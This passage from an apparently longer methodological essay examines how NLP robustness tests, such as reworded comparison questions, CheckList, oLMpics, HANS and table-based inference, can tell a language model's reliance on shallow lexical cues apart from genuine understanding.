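"Less recently" also replaces "later" and "more recently", and there it is a true opposite. The same edited question can therefore come from two originals that ask for different films. For example, "Which film came out less recently, *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu*?" can come from the question with "earlier" or the one with "later". If the researchers reversed the recorded answer every time, the new answer would be *Blind Shaft* (2003) in the first case and *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932) in the second. No model could get both right,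 because the question and passage are identical.

In questions that originally said "first" or "earlier", a reversed answer key would penalise models that interpret "less recently" correctly and reward models that take it to mean "more recently". This would bias the results in favour of the lexical pattern that the test was meant to expose, rather than just add noise.

Let s be the share of edited questions with a wrong recorded answer, and suppose that a model reads the same share a of questions correctly whether or not the key is right. It scores on the questions it reads correctly if the key is right, and on those it misreads if the key is wrong:

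score = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s

A perfect reader has a = 1 and would score 1 − s, or slightly more in practice because F1 gives some credit when the two titles share words. If a fifth of the answers in the key were wrong, it would score about 80%. A model that guessed would still score 50%, because the errors would raise its score as often as they lowered it.

If s = 0.2, RoBERTa-large's score of 77.2 would mean that it read 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% for BERT-large and 64% for BERT-base. If s = 0.23, a model that read every question correctly would score about 77. RoBERTa-large may therefore have read every phrase correctly and lost points only because of the answer key.

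Errors in the answer key can't account for all the losses, though. RoBERTa-large and BERT-base answered the same questions and were marked with the same key. Their scores differ by 19 points, so they must have given different answers to at least about 19% of the questions. When two models choose different titles, at least one is wrong, so one of the two must have answered at least about 9.5% of the questions incorrectly. On the original wording, neither lost more than two points. The unseen phrases therefore caused mistakes in at least one of these models, whatever errors the key contained.

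### Evidence about the answer key

Ray Choudhury and colleagues don't describe how they set the answers for the edited questions. They call the replacements antonyms and require an edit to change the correct answer, so they plausibly reversed every answer automatically. They could also have worked out each answer from the dates, in which case the answers would be right and some of the edited questions would be paraphrases of the originals. Or the mistake may be only in the printed list and not in the questions they used.

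How Ray Choudhury and colleagues labelled the "less recently" questions is unknown. The edited questions would show this, but there is no sign that they were released. Augenstein, a co-author, keeps a list of *Selected Publications* that links to code or data for several of her other papers but not for this one. The conference archive's entry for the paper lists three existing datasets and no new data or code.

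The share of questions that a reversed key would spoil is also unknown, but the templates in Ho and colleagues' collection allow a rough estimate. They print the wording of ten templates for a related type of question, which compares the ages of two films' directors. Three use "first", two "earlier", two "older", two "later" and one "younger". Words that call for the earlier date outnumber the others by 7 to 3, close to the ratio of 2.1 to 1 in the training data of the 2022 study. If the edited questions had this mix, and a third of those with "earlier" received "less recently", the spoiled share would be

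s = 0.30 + 0.20/3 ≈ 0.37

A perfect reader would then score about 63%, but RoBERTa-large scored 77.2%. If the estimate is roughly right, either the answer key was not reversed for these questions, or RoBERTa-large misread many of them and had its wrong answers marked correct.

BERT-small's results suggest that the answer key is correct. It did better on the unseen phrases than on their familiar opposites, 57.1 against 45.3, which is odd for the weakest of the five models. On the original questions, it seems to have picked the earlier date about 87% of the time when that was correct and about 72% of the time when it was not. Suppose it kept this habit on unfamiliar phrases and picked the earlier date 80% of the time.

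The three words that call for the earlier date account for about 68% of the training questions (2.1 out of every 3.1). If the test questions had the same mix and every answer was reversed, the later date would be correct in 68% of them and the earlier date in 32%. BERT-small's expected score would be

0.68 × 0.20 + 0.32 × 0.80 ≈ 0.39

That is far below 57.1. Now suppose instead that the key followed the literal meaning of the phrases, and that 30% of the questions had "less recently" in place of "first" or "earlier". The earlier date would be correct in those questions too, which raises its share from 32% to 62%:

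0.62 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.20 ≈ 0.57

A share of 30% gives almost exactly the reported score. It is fairly close to the 37% estimated from the templates, which would give an expected score of 61%. On this account, BERT-small understood the unseen phrases no better than the familiar ones. It kept picking the earlier date, which happened to be correct more often than after the familiar swap.

This calculation assumes that BERT-small kept its habit, and other explanations remain possible. If BERT-small associated "recently" with the later date, a reversed key could also have raised its score. Its poor results on the group of words that includes "more recently" make this unlikely but don't rule it out. Its answers may also have been random. It would then have scored about 50 under either key, and could have reached 57 by chance if the test was small. If the key was correct, RoBERTa-large's 22-point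 loss comes from real mistakes, and the case that these models memorise lexical patterns is stronger than the replacement list makes it look.

### How people would do on the new questions

Under Ray Choudhury and colleagues' criterion, a change of wording counts against a model only if it doesn't trouble a competent speaker, and several of the new phrases might. "More old" is ungrammatical, though easy to understand. "Thereafter" normally refers back to an earlier event, but "Which film came out thereafter?" doesn't mention one. "More junior" often describes rank, and "more mature" can describe someone's character.

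The replacements for "older" are especially strange for people who died long ago. "Who is older, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" would become "Who is less grown-up, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" The intended answer is Einstein, who was born 70 years later. A reader might guess the intended meaning, but might also object that both men were adults. If the test included questions about which of two universities is older, the same list would change "older" to "less grown-up" there too.

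Ray Choudhury and colleagues didn't have people answer the reworded questions. The existing human scores are for ordinary wording. Ho and colleagues gave graduate students 100 questions of various types from their collection, with three students answering each question. The students' answers matched the recorded answer 81% of the time on average, or 91% when counting only the best of the three answers to each question.

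Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, tested 40 crowd workers on questions from the same collection. Given a question and the paragraphs needed to answer it, the workers were right 80.2% of the time. Their most common mistakes were answering a different question from the one asked, such as "who" instead of "when", and confusing people with similar names.

Neither figure is a fair standard for the encoders. Both include question types other than comparison, and the people had to find the facts in longer texts than the encoders' passages of two or three sentences. A better comparison is another task in which Su and colleagues gave the workers the original question, the simpler questions it breaks down into, and the answers to those simpler questions. For a question about two films, the workers would see both release dates and only have to choose between them. They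 were right 97.3% of the time and took about nine seconds per question, so people evidently find this last step easy when the wording is ordinary.

Using the new phrases in the same task would provide the missing baseline. Researchers could show people two birth dates, ask who is "less grown-up" or "more junior", and record how often they give the intended answer for each phrase. If nearly everyone understood "longer ago" but people split over "thereafter", only mistakes on "longer ago" would count against a model.

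## Controls that tell an unfamiliar word from a missing operation

A model that fails on "more junior" or "less old" may not know the adjective, may mishandle "less", or may be unable to compare dates without a familiar comparison word. Ray Choudhury and colleagues changed the wording and the correct answer in a single edit, so their scores don't show which of these causes a failure. An experiment that changes the two independently can better distinguish the causes, and several tests published between 2019 and 2026 include parts of such an experiment.

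### Four versions of one question

Suppose a passage says Ana was born in 1950 and Ben in 1980, and the original question is "Who is older, Ana or Ben?" An experimenter can keep the familiar wording or use a phrase absent from training, and in either case can keep the answer or reverse it.

| | Answer kept (Ana) | Answer reversed (Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Who is older? | Who is younger? |
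| Unseen wording | Who is more senior? | Who is more junior? |

Ray Choudhury and colleagues measured three of these conditions in 2022. They did not set out to test unseen wording that leaves the answer unchanged, although a few of their replacements seem to do so by mistake.

Let F and U stand for familiar and unseen wording, and K and R for an answer kept or reversed, so that UK is the score on questions like "Who is more senior?" The interaction is

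I = (UK − UR) − (FK − FR)

The first bracket is the number of points a model loses when the answer reverses and the wording is unseen, and the second is the same loss with familiar wording. If I is close to zero, the new wording lowers the score by about the same amount whichever person is the right answer. If I is large, the new wording pushes the model towards choosing one of the two people.

The scores in the next two tables are invented. Three of the four are the same in both tables and close to BERT-base's scores in 2022. The fourth, for unseen wording that leaves the answer unchanged, differs.

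*Invented scores that point to an unknown word*

| | Answer kept | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 98 | 92 |
| Unseen wording | 60 | 58 |

I = (60 − 58) − (98 − 92) = −4

*Invented scores that point to a fixed habit*

| | Answer kept | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 98 | 92 |
| Unseen wording | 96 | 58 |

I = (96 − 58) − (98 − 92) = 32

The model in the first table does little better than guessing on both unseen phrases, as expected if it had learned neither. The model in the second table may interpret a little over half of the unseen phrases correctly and default to the earlier birth year for the rest. That default is right for "more senior" and wrong for "more junior". Both models score 58 on unseen wording with a reversed answer, the only unseen-wording condition planned for the 2022 study.

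Another possible explanation for the second table is that the model has learned "senior" better than "junior". One pair of phrases can't rule this out. Across several pairs, a tendency to pick the earlier year should favour the same side every time, whereas gaps in vocabulary should favour different sides in different pairs.

The interaction has to be calculated separately for original questions that ask for the earlier date and those that ask for the later one. If half of the original questions ask who is younger, "more junior" keeps the answer in that half and "more senior" reverses it. In that half, the habit raises the score for reversed answers instead of kept ones, so the two effects cancel over the whole set and the interaction is zero.

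The interaction can also fail to detect a model that ignores "less". Such a model treats "less young" as "young" and "less old" as "old", so it gets both versions wrong and its interaction is again about zero. But it scores far below 50 on both, which neither guessing nor a preference for one date would produce. Training contained "older" and "younger", so a model that fails on "less old" and "less young" but succeeds on "more senior" and "more junior" probably has trouble with "less" rather than the adjectives.

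### Pairs, phrases, training runs and people

Scoring the four versions of a question together is more informative than averaging each version separately. A model that guesses and a model that always picks the earlier year both average 50% over the two unseen versions, but the guessing model gets both versions right for 25% of the pairs of people, while the other model never does.

Pairing also makes it possible to estimate the margin of error. For each pair of people, count each version as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it's wrong, and put the four numbers into the formula for I. The average of the results is the interaction, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With 400 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.8,

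0.8 / √400 = 0.04,

or 4 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points. An interaction of −4 could then be chance, but one of 32 could not.

This margin doesn't cover differences between phrases, so each phrase still needs its own score. It also doesn't cover differences between training runs. Two runs can produce different models because fine-tuning starts from a randomly initialised output layer and usually takes the examples in a random order. Ray Choudhury and colleagues trained each encoder three times and found that its scores on the ordinary validation questions had a standard deviation of at most 0.72 points. The spread could be much larger on unseen phrases, because every run trains the model on "older" but nothing in the training data determines what it should do with "more junior". The experimenter should calculate the interaction for each run and report the range.

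Human participants should also answer all four versions. If they too find "more junior" harder than "more senior", part of the interaction comes from the phrases themselves, and only the amount beyond what humans show is evidence against the model.

### Testing the word without the dates

Even with these precautions, a model could score low on both unseen phrases either because it doesn't know the words or because it can't apply them to birth years.

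*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) addresses a similar ambiguity in tests where language models must work under unusual rules, such as adding numbers in base 9. A model might fail because it ignores the instruction and adds in base 10. The study therefore includes a "comprehension check", in which the model gets the same instruction but only has to give the next whole number (in base 9, 20 follows 18). If a model passes the check but fails at addition, the addition itself is more likely to be the problem.

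A check of whether a model knows a comparison word could use a passage that states the relation outright, such as "Ben is younger than Ana", with the question "Who is more junior?" There are no dates to compare, so the model only has to connect "junior" with "younger". The check should also include the question "Who is younger?" about the same passage, because a model that learned the task from passages with dates might fail on this one even if it knows the word "junior".

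In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran tests much like this one. Their method, CheckList, tests one ability at a time with large sets of simple examples, most of them generated from templates. In its invariance tests, an edit should leave the output unchanged, and in its directional tests, an edit should change the output in a known way. These correspond to keeping and reversing the answer. For reading comprehension, they tested a BERT-large fine-tuned on SQuAD, with an F1 of 93.2 on that dataset. The table gives the model's failure rates on five sets of examples.

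| What the set tests | Passage | Question | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Victoria is younger than Dylan. | Who is less young? | 20.0% |
| Opposite adjective | Jacob is shorter than Kimberly. | Who is taller? | 67.3% |
| "More" or "less" with an opposite | Jeremy is more optimistic than Taylor. | Who is more pessimistic? | 100.0% |
| "Most" and "least" | Anna is worried about the project. Matthew is extremely worried about the project. | Who is least worried about the project? | 91.3% |
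| Order in time | Logan became a farmer before Danielle did. | Who became a farmer last? | 82.9% |

A model that chose between the two names at random would fail half the time. BERT-large did better than that on the comparison set and worse on the other four. Its errors on those four were therefore systematic, unless it often marked something other than a name. In the printed example for "more pessimistic", it chose Jeremy, who is more optimistic in the passage. It may have connected "more" in the question with "more" in the passage, or it may tend to choose the first name mentioned. That tendency can't explain the "least worried" example, where it chose Matthew, the second person mentioned.

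None of these passages contains a number, so BERT-large's failures on them did not involve comparing dates. This makes it more plausible that some of the losses in the 2022 study came from the words rather than the comparison. The evidence is indirect, though, because BERT-large was fine-tuned on SQuAD and not on thousands of comparison questions. Fine-tuning on "older" and "younger" might have taught it more about opposites.

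Ribeiro and colleagues also tested "less" on its own, using BERT-base and RoBERTa-base models fine-tuned to judge whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Both models were about 91% accurate on the ordinary test. "How can I become more optimistic?" and "How can I become less pessimistic?" should count as the same question, but BERT-base failed on 69.4% of such pairs and RoBERTa-base failed on all of them.

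Two of the other tests show why an experimenter needs both kinds of answer. RoBERTa-base made no errors on question pairs that contrast becoming "a biased person" with becoming "a person who is not biased", but it failed on 88.6% of pairs such as "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which mean roughly the same. A model that labels two questions as different whenever one contains "not" would also do well on the first test and badly on the second, so RoBERTa-base's perfect score on the first is poor evidence that it understands negation.

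### Ages, birth years and the numbers that usually go with them

*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) instead varies the numbers while keeping the comparison words the same. It tested encoders without fine-tuning them, so any ability to compare had to come from pretraining. Each test sentence had the form "A 21 year old person is ___ than me in age", followed by the speaker's age. The model's answer was whichever of "younger" and "older" it assigned the higher probability in the gap.

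In 2019, RoBERTa-large was right 98% of the time when comparing two people's ages, while BERT-large scored 50%, no better than guessing. RoBERTa-large scored 76% when the sentences gave birth years instead of ages, which requires reversing the comparison because the person with the larger number is the younger one.

Talmor and colleagues then put typical ages into the sentence about birth years, as in "A person born in 21", and typical birth years into the sentence about ages.

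| | Numbers like 21 and 35 | Numbers like 1980 and 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about ages | 98% correct | Always answered "older" |
| Sentence about birth years | 12% correct | 76% correct |

The score of 12% is too low for guessing, so RoBERTa-large must have compared the numbers. But it treated 21 and 35 as ages even though the sentence called them years of birth. The two scores add up to 110%, so if both sentences used the same pairs of numbers, it answered both correctly for at least 10% of the pairs. For the rest, its answers may have depended only on the numbers.

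With numbers in the thousands, the sentence did make a difference. RoBERTa-large compared 1980 and 2000 fairly well as birth years, but always answered "older" when they were given as ages. Talmor and colleagues suggest that this may come from a slight preference for "older" that models showed in neutral sentences. RoBERTa-large therefore failed for two different reasons, comparing the numbers in the wrong direction in one case and falling back on a default answer in the other.

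The combinations are unusual, but the arithmetic is easy. People might read "born in 21" as 1921, and that person would still be older than someone born in 35. "A 1980 year old person" is absurd, but a reader could still compare 1980 with 2000. Talmor and colleagues report 100% human accuracy on the ordinary age sentences, but they tested only two people, both authors, and give no human score for the sentences with exchanged numbers.

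Talmor and colleagues argue that a model that succeeds without fine-tuning has the skill being tested, while one that fails may only have trouble with the phrasing. They are right about failure, but their own results show that success needs qualifying too. RoBERTa-large's score of 98% showed that it could compare ages in the usual range, but exchanging the numbers showed how narrow that ability was. The phrasing also favoured the models, since Talmor and colleagues tried several versions and kept the one on which the models did best on average.

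Another control replaces important words with nonsense. The researchers trained only the part of each model that predicts the masked word, using increasing numbers of examples. They then repeated the training with words such as "blah" in place of "age" and "than". RoBERTa-large's accuracy, averaged over the different amounts of training with more weight on the smaller amounts, fell by 31 points. A BERT model pretrained by masking whole words lost only 13 points, even though it reached 100% on the normal sentences with enough examples. It seems to have learned much of the task from the new examples and relied less on what it already knew about the words.

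The same idea would improve the test with unseen comparison words. An experimenter could ask "Who is more blah, Ana or Ben?" and record how often the model picks the earlier year. A model that answers "more junior" questions exactly as it answers "more blah" questions gets no information from "junior", whatever its score.

*Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) repeated the *oLMpics* tests on 29 models. On the age-comparison test, RoBERTa-large scored 98.6% and the largest ALBERT model scored 95.4%, while BERT-base and BERT-large again scored about 50%. An encoder can therefore learn to compare ages from filling in masked words, but many don't.

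Lialin and colleagues also found that adding a full stop to the end of a sentence changed the score by more than 10 points in 6% of the combinations of model and *oLMpics* task. On a separate test that asks for the last word of a passage, adding one raised BERT's score from 3% to 52.9%. A likely reason is that BERT predicts a full stop for the gap when the sentence doesn't already end with one. The low score without the full stop is therefore not good evidence that BERT lacks common sense. Before attributing a drop to the meaning of a new phrase, an experimenter should measure how much the score changes after edits that preserve the meaning.

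### Synonyms in a test of deduction

The 2022 comparison study had no condition that changed the words while keeping the answer the same. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2022) used one to test simple deductions in *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?* They trained encoders on examples such as "A bird can fly. A raven is a bird", from which it follows that a raven can fly. In one version of the task, the model has to fill in the word "raven", which is hidden in the conclusion. In another, the model labels the whole conclusion true or false.

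Yuan and colleagues then had a program replace words in the premises with synonyms from a dictionary database, each with a probability of 50%. "A bird can fly" might become "A fowl can fly". The table shows how often BERT-base supplied the right hidden word in their 2022 tests, on the existing collection "Leap of Thought" and on a set of examples the researchers built from the database Wikidata. They trained the model to fill gaps in two ways, hiding either random words or only the answer.

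| Model | Leap of Thought, original | Leap of Thought, synonyms | Wikidata, original | Wikidata, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on deduction | 13.2% | 20.0% | 27.1% | 15.3% |
| Trained with random words hidden | 98.4% | 64.4% | 99.0% | 61.8% |
| Trained with only the answer hidden | 99.7% | 64.7% | 100.0% | 62.4% |

The trained models lost between 34 and 38 points, while the model without this training gained 7 points on one set and lost 12 on the other. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that such models memorise which words occur together. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the untrained model started at only 27% on the Wikidata examples and couldn't have lost 38 points. It lost 44% of its original score on those examples, more than the 38% that the trained models lost.

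An error does not always mean that the model failed to make the deduction. If the program replaced "raven" in the premises as well, the model might reasonably supply the new word and be marked wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring rejects correct synonyms. Some replacements, such as "fowl" for "raven", also change the meaning, since a raven is not a fowl in the usual sense.

Losses were smaller in the version with true and false labels, which avoids the scoring problem. BERT-base fell from 94.7% to 84.5% and RoBERTa-large from 99.4% to 94.3%. This is partly because a model can guess a label correctly half the time. After the usual correction for guessing (twice the score minus 1), BERT-base's loss is about 20 points instead of 10. That is still well below the 34 points it lost in the gap-filling version, which suggests that gap-filling exaggerates the effect, although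 the two versions don't use exactly the same examples.

Yuan and colleagues also reversed the answer by adding "not" to the conclusion. For example, if "A raven can fly" is true, "A raven cannot fly" is false. BERT-base got 9.3% of these labels right. If it had ignored "not", it would have kept its old labels and been right only on the 5.3% of conclusions it originally got wrong, so it mostly ignored the word. RoBERTa-large scored 35.9%, and by the same reasoning it changed its label correctly for at least 35% of the examples.

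A new noun hurt BERT-base's performance much less than a familiar "not" did. This is hard to explain by vocabulary alone, because "not" is a common word and appears in some of the premises. But Yuan and colleagues did not combine the two edits. Their study has no examples that pair unseen wording with a reversed answer, and the comparison study has none that pair unseen wording with an unchanged answer, so neither has all the scores needed to measure the interaction.

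### Telling recall from calculation

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses rewording and a change of meaning as separate edits to test three much larger decoder-only models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but they could sometimes solve school mathematics problems without doing so. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had calculated those answers internally or remembered them.

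They predicted that a model that had memorised the answer to a problem would keep giving it after a small edit changed the problem's meaning, and might get the problem wrong when it was merely reworded. A model that calculates should change its answer after the edit and keep it after the rewording. To test this, they changed the meaning by altering one number, and changed only the wording by having another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, paraphrase the problem with all its numbers intact. The table gives the results for English.

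| Model size | Number changed, old answer given without written reasoning | Number changed, old answer given with written reasoning | Paraphrase solved without written reasoning | Paraphrase solved with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some answers but calculate most of them. Current models of this kind are therefore far more robust to rewording than the 2022 encoders, at least on school mathematics when they can write out their reasoning.

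These scores can overstate memorisation. A model may give the old answer because it is still correct, as Liu and colleagues estimate it is for around 10% of the edited problems. They also allowed ten attempts and counted the old answer if it appeared in any of them, so a model could seem to have memorised an answer after giving it only once.

The number-change test could also err in the other direction. It measured whether a model repeated the old answer after a number changed, not whether it found the new one. A model that recalled the old answer only when it recognised all the numbers would give a different answer after the edit, perhaps nonsense, and would be wrongly counted as calculating. It could also pass the paraphrase test, which leaves every number the same. Scoring the new answers would identify such a model.

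Failure on a paraphrase has innocent explanations as well. The new version may contain a word the model doesn't know, which is the original problem with "more junior". Luck also plays a part, because the test includes only problems that a model had already solved at least once in ten attempts without written reasoning. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten new attempts is

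1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

It would therefore fail such a problem about a third of the time even if nobody changed a word. Rerunning the unedited problems would show how much of the loss comes from paraphrasing.

An encoder with a separate routine for each familiar comparison word would fit neither prediction. It would change its answer correctly when "older" becomes "younger", as a model that calculates should, but it could still answer wrongly when "older" becomes "more senior", as a model that memorises might.

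## Setting word overlap and other cues against the correct answer

A model that fails on "more junior" may not know the phrase. Tests for shortcuts can avoid this problem by using only familiar words. The experimenter picks a cue the model may rely on, such as the word "not", and writes items on which the cue points to one answer and the correct rule to another. The test also needs items on which the cue and the rule agree, so a model can't pass by always giving the same answer.

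### Word overlap in natural language inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, the best-known test of this kind, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that NLI models often check whether the hypothesis repeats words from the premise rather than whether the premise entails it. The table gives three versions of this shortcut, each with a sentence pair for which it wrongly predicts entailment.

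| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

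These heuristics work well on ordinary data. Of the 2,419 MultiNLI training examples whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 (89%) are entailments. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can handle them with a separate cue for negation. All 2,419 examples make up only 0.6% of the training set, so a model loses almost no accuracy on ordinary data by getting the exceptions wrong.

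HANS has 30 templates, ten for each heuristic, and a program generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. Each heuristic gives the right label on five of its templates and the wrong label on the other five. McCoy and colleagues chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MultiNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary is an unlikely reason for failure.

BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on that collection's own test set in 2019. The next table gives its accuracy on HANS.

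| Heuristic | Items where the heuristic is right | Items where the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would give 50%. BERT scored far below that on pairs where the heuristics fail, as a model that follows them would. It didn't follow them completely, though. On the lexical overlap items, it labelled 95% of the entailed pairs and 84% of the non-entailed pairs as entailment, so it distinguished them slightly. It correctly classified 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but none of the pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

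Parts of HANS are hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so overlap doesn't seem to have misled them. Some of the subsequence items resemble sentences that psychologists use because readers misread them. BERT's errors on those items are weaker evidence that it relies on overlap than its 0% on swaps.

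Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI. BERT scored about 52% on HANS overall, close to its 2019 average of 55%, and RoBERTa scored 74%.

Ravuru and Srivastava also automated the search for cues. In their system, a language model proposes cues as short programs, such as one that checks for a negation in the hypothesis, and a statistical test keeps those associated with a particular label. Another language model then edits examples to remove a cue without changing the correct answer. If the edit makes the classifier less likely to give the cue's label, the classifier was relying on the cue or on something else the edit removed. Of ten cues found in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it was strongly associated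 with contradiction in the data, so a correlation in the training data isn't enough to show that a model uses it.

### Adding the missing examples to training

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's training data. These pairs came from the same 30 templates as HANS but included none of its test items. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS and did not fall on MultiNLI. But BERT could have reached 100% on HANS by learning a label for each template.

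To check, they repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 sentence types and testing BERT on those six. The table shows some of the results.

| Withheld pair | Does the second sentence follow? | MultiNLI only | With the other HANS-like types |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | No | 0% | 100% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | No | 25% | 97% |
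| "The tourists by the actor called the authors." / "The tourists called the authors." | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors." / "The artists saw the authors." | No | 8% | 84% |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager." / "The lawyers advised the manager." | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor." / "The senators ran." | No | 50% | 100% |
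| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors." / "The banker ran." | Yes | 100% | 3% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | No | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists." / "The tourists supported the authors." | Yes | 100% | 0% |

Some of these results suggest that BERT learned more than templates. It handled sentences with "probably" and "certainly" correctly even though the added examples contained neither type. It must have combined what it had already learned about these adverbs with a new tendency not to rely on word overlap. It also did well on both kinds of sentence with a phrase like "behind the manager".

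In other results, BERT seems to have replaced old patterns with new ones. Its perfect score on "unless" means little, because it also rejected nearly every pair with "because". The passives are the clearest case. In one run, all the passives in the added data were entailed, and in another none were. Each time, BERT gave the withheld passives the same label as the added ones and got all of them wrong.

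Among the sentence types withheld from training, BERT's accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on the 15 where word overlap gives the wrong label, but fell from 98% to 73% on the 15 where it gives the right one. Its average accuracy across all 30 types therefore rose by only about nine points, from 55% to 64%. Much of the improvement on the types where overlap misleads came from answering "non-entailment" more often.

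McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a different dataset of sentences that compare things, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". After training on HANS-like examples, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They suspect the gain was smaller for long sentences because most HANS sentences are short. If BERT had learned that swapping the two sides of a comparison matters, its accuracy should not depend so much on length.

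### Different models from the same training data

These scores could also depend on chance in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
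| HANS, all lexical overlap items where the heuristic is wrong | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Phrases like "behind the manager", non-entailment | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passives, non-entailment | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On MultiNLI, any two of the models gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average, so the ordinary test barely shows how differently they behave on HANS. The BERT model tested in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* scored 0% on swaps, at the bottom of the range. However, luck in training can't explain the largest gains from adding HANS-like examples, since the model trained with them scored 100% on swaps and none of the 100 runs exceeded 66%.

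The lexical overlap scores in the second row have a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. If a researcher trains a model three times and averages the scores, the standard error is

12 / √3 ≈ 7 points.

With such averages, a gap of about 10 points between two models could easily be chance. BERT-medium's six-point lead over BERT-base on the unseen comparison phrases also comes from three runs of each model. If scores on those phrases vary between runs as much as HANS scores do, that lead could easily be chance too.

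McCoy, Min and Linzen think that many settings of the weights fit MultiNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. Juneja and colleagues examined the same 100 models in 2022. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found separate basins, or low regions, of the training loss for models that used grammar on the overlap items and models that treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Whether BERT learns a rule or a pattern from MultiNLI may therefore depend on the run.

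*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) finds that model performance varies widely across out-of-distribution test sets and recommends using several.

### Evidence in tables

HANS tests how a model relates two sentences. A model might also largely ignore the premise and classify the hypothesis by its wording, as the hypothesis-only networks do. *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2022) tests for this using tables as premises, because removing one row usually leaves the rest of the table intact.

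A 2022 study fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on InfoTabS, a set of 23,738 pairs that each match a Wikipedia fact box (the premise) with a sentence about it (the hypothesis). A program turned each row of the box into a simple sentence, such as "The genre of *Breakfast in America* is pop". The model scored 75% on the ordinary test set, compared with 84% for people and 60% for a model that saw only the hypotheses.

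Crowd workers marked the rows needed to judge each hypothesis. Removing a necessary row makes the correct label neutral. Removing an unnecessary row or reordering the rows should make no difference. The table shows how often the model's response was wrong, averaged over three test sets.

| Change to the table | After an "entailment" prediction | After a "contradiction" prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary row removed | 75.8% | 78.6% |
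| Unnecessary row removed | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Rows reordered | 12.0% | 11.4% |

The model usually kept predicting entailment or contradiction when the table no longer supported either. Gupta and colleagues also tested which rows the model used, counting a row as used if removing it changed the prediction. By this measure, the model used all the necessary rows for 27% of the hypotheses and no rows for 46%. This measure probably understates the model's use of the table, since removing one row may not change the prediction if another row supports the same answer.

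Next, annotators altered the tables so that the correct label switched between entailment and contradiction. For example, changing an album's release month can make a false sentence about its release true. Accuracy fell from 72% on the original tables to 44% on the altered ones. Gupta and colleagues estimate that about 87% of the new labels are correct, so label errors may explain some of the drop. When they altered tables and hypotheses together so that the label stayed the same, accuracy was 70%. These tables also contradicted real-world facts, so false facts alone lowered accuracy only slightly.

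Gupta and colleagues tested whether the model answered from facts it had picked up in pretraining. They set aside the hypotheses that the hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, since their wording might reveal the answer. They then counted the cases in which the full model was right about the original table and wrong about the altered one. They attribute these cases, which made up 11.8% of the test pairs, to pretrained knowledge.

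Their results make this doubtful. The opposite case, in which the model was wrong about the original table and right about the altered one, made up 11.4%. Remembering the real facts can't explain those errors, so much of the 11.8% may also be ordinary error. Some real bias could still be hidden if cues in the wording favoured the new label.

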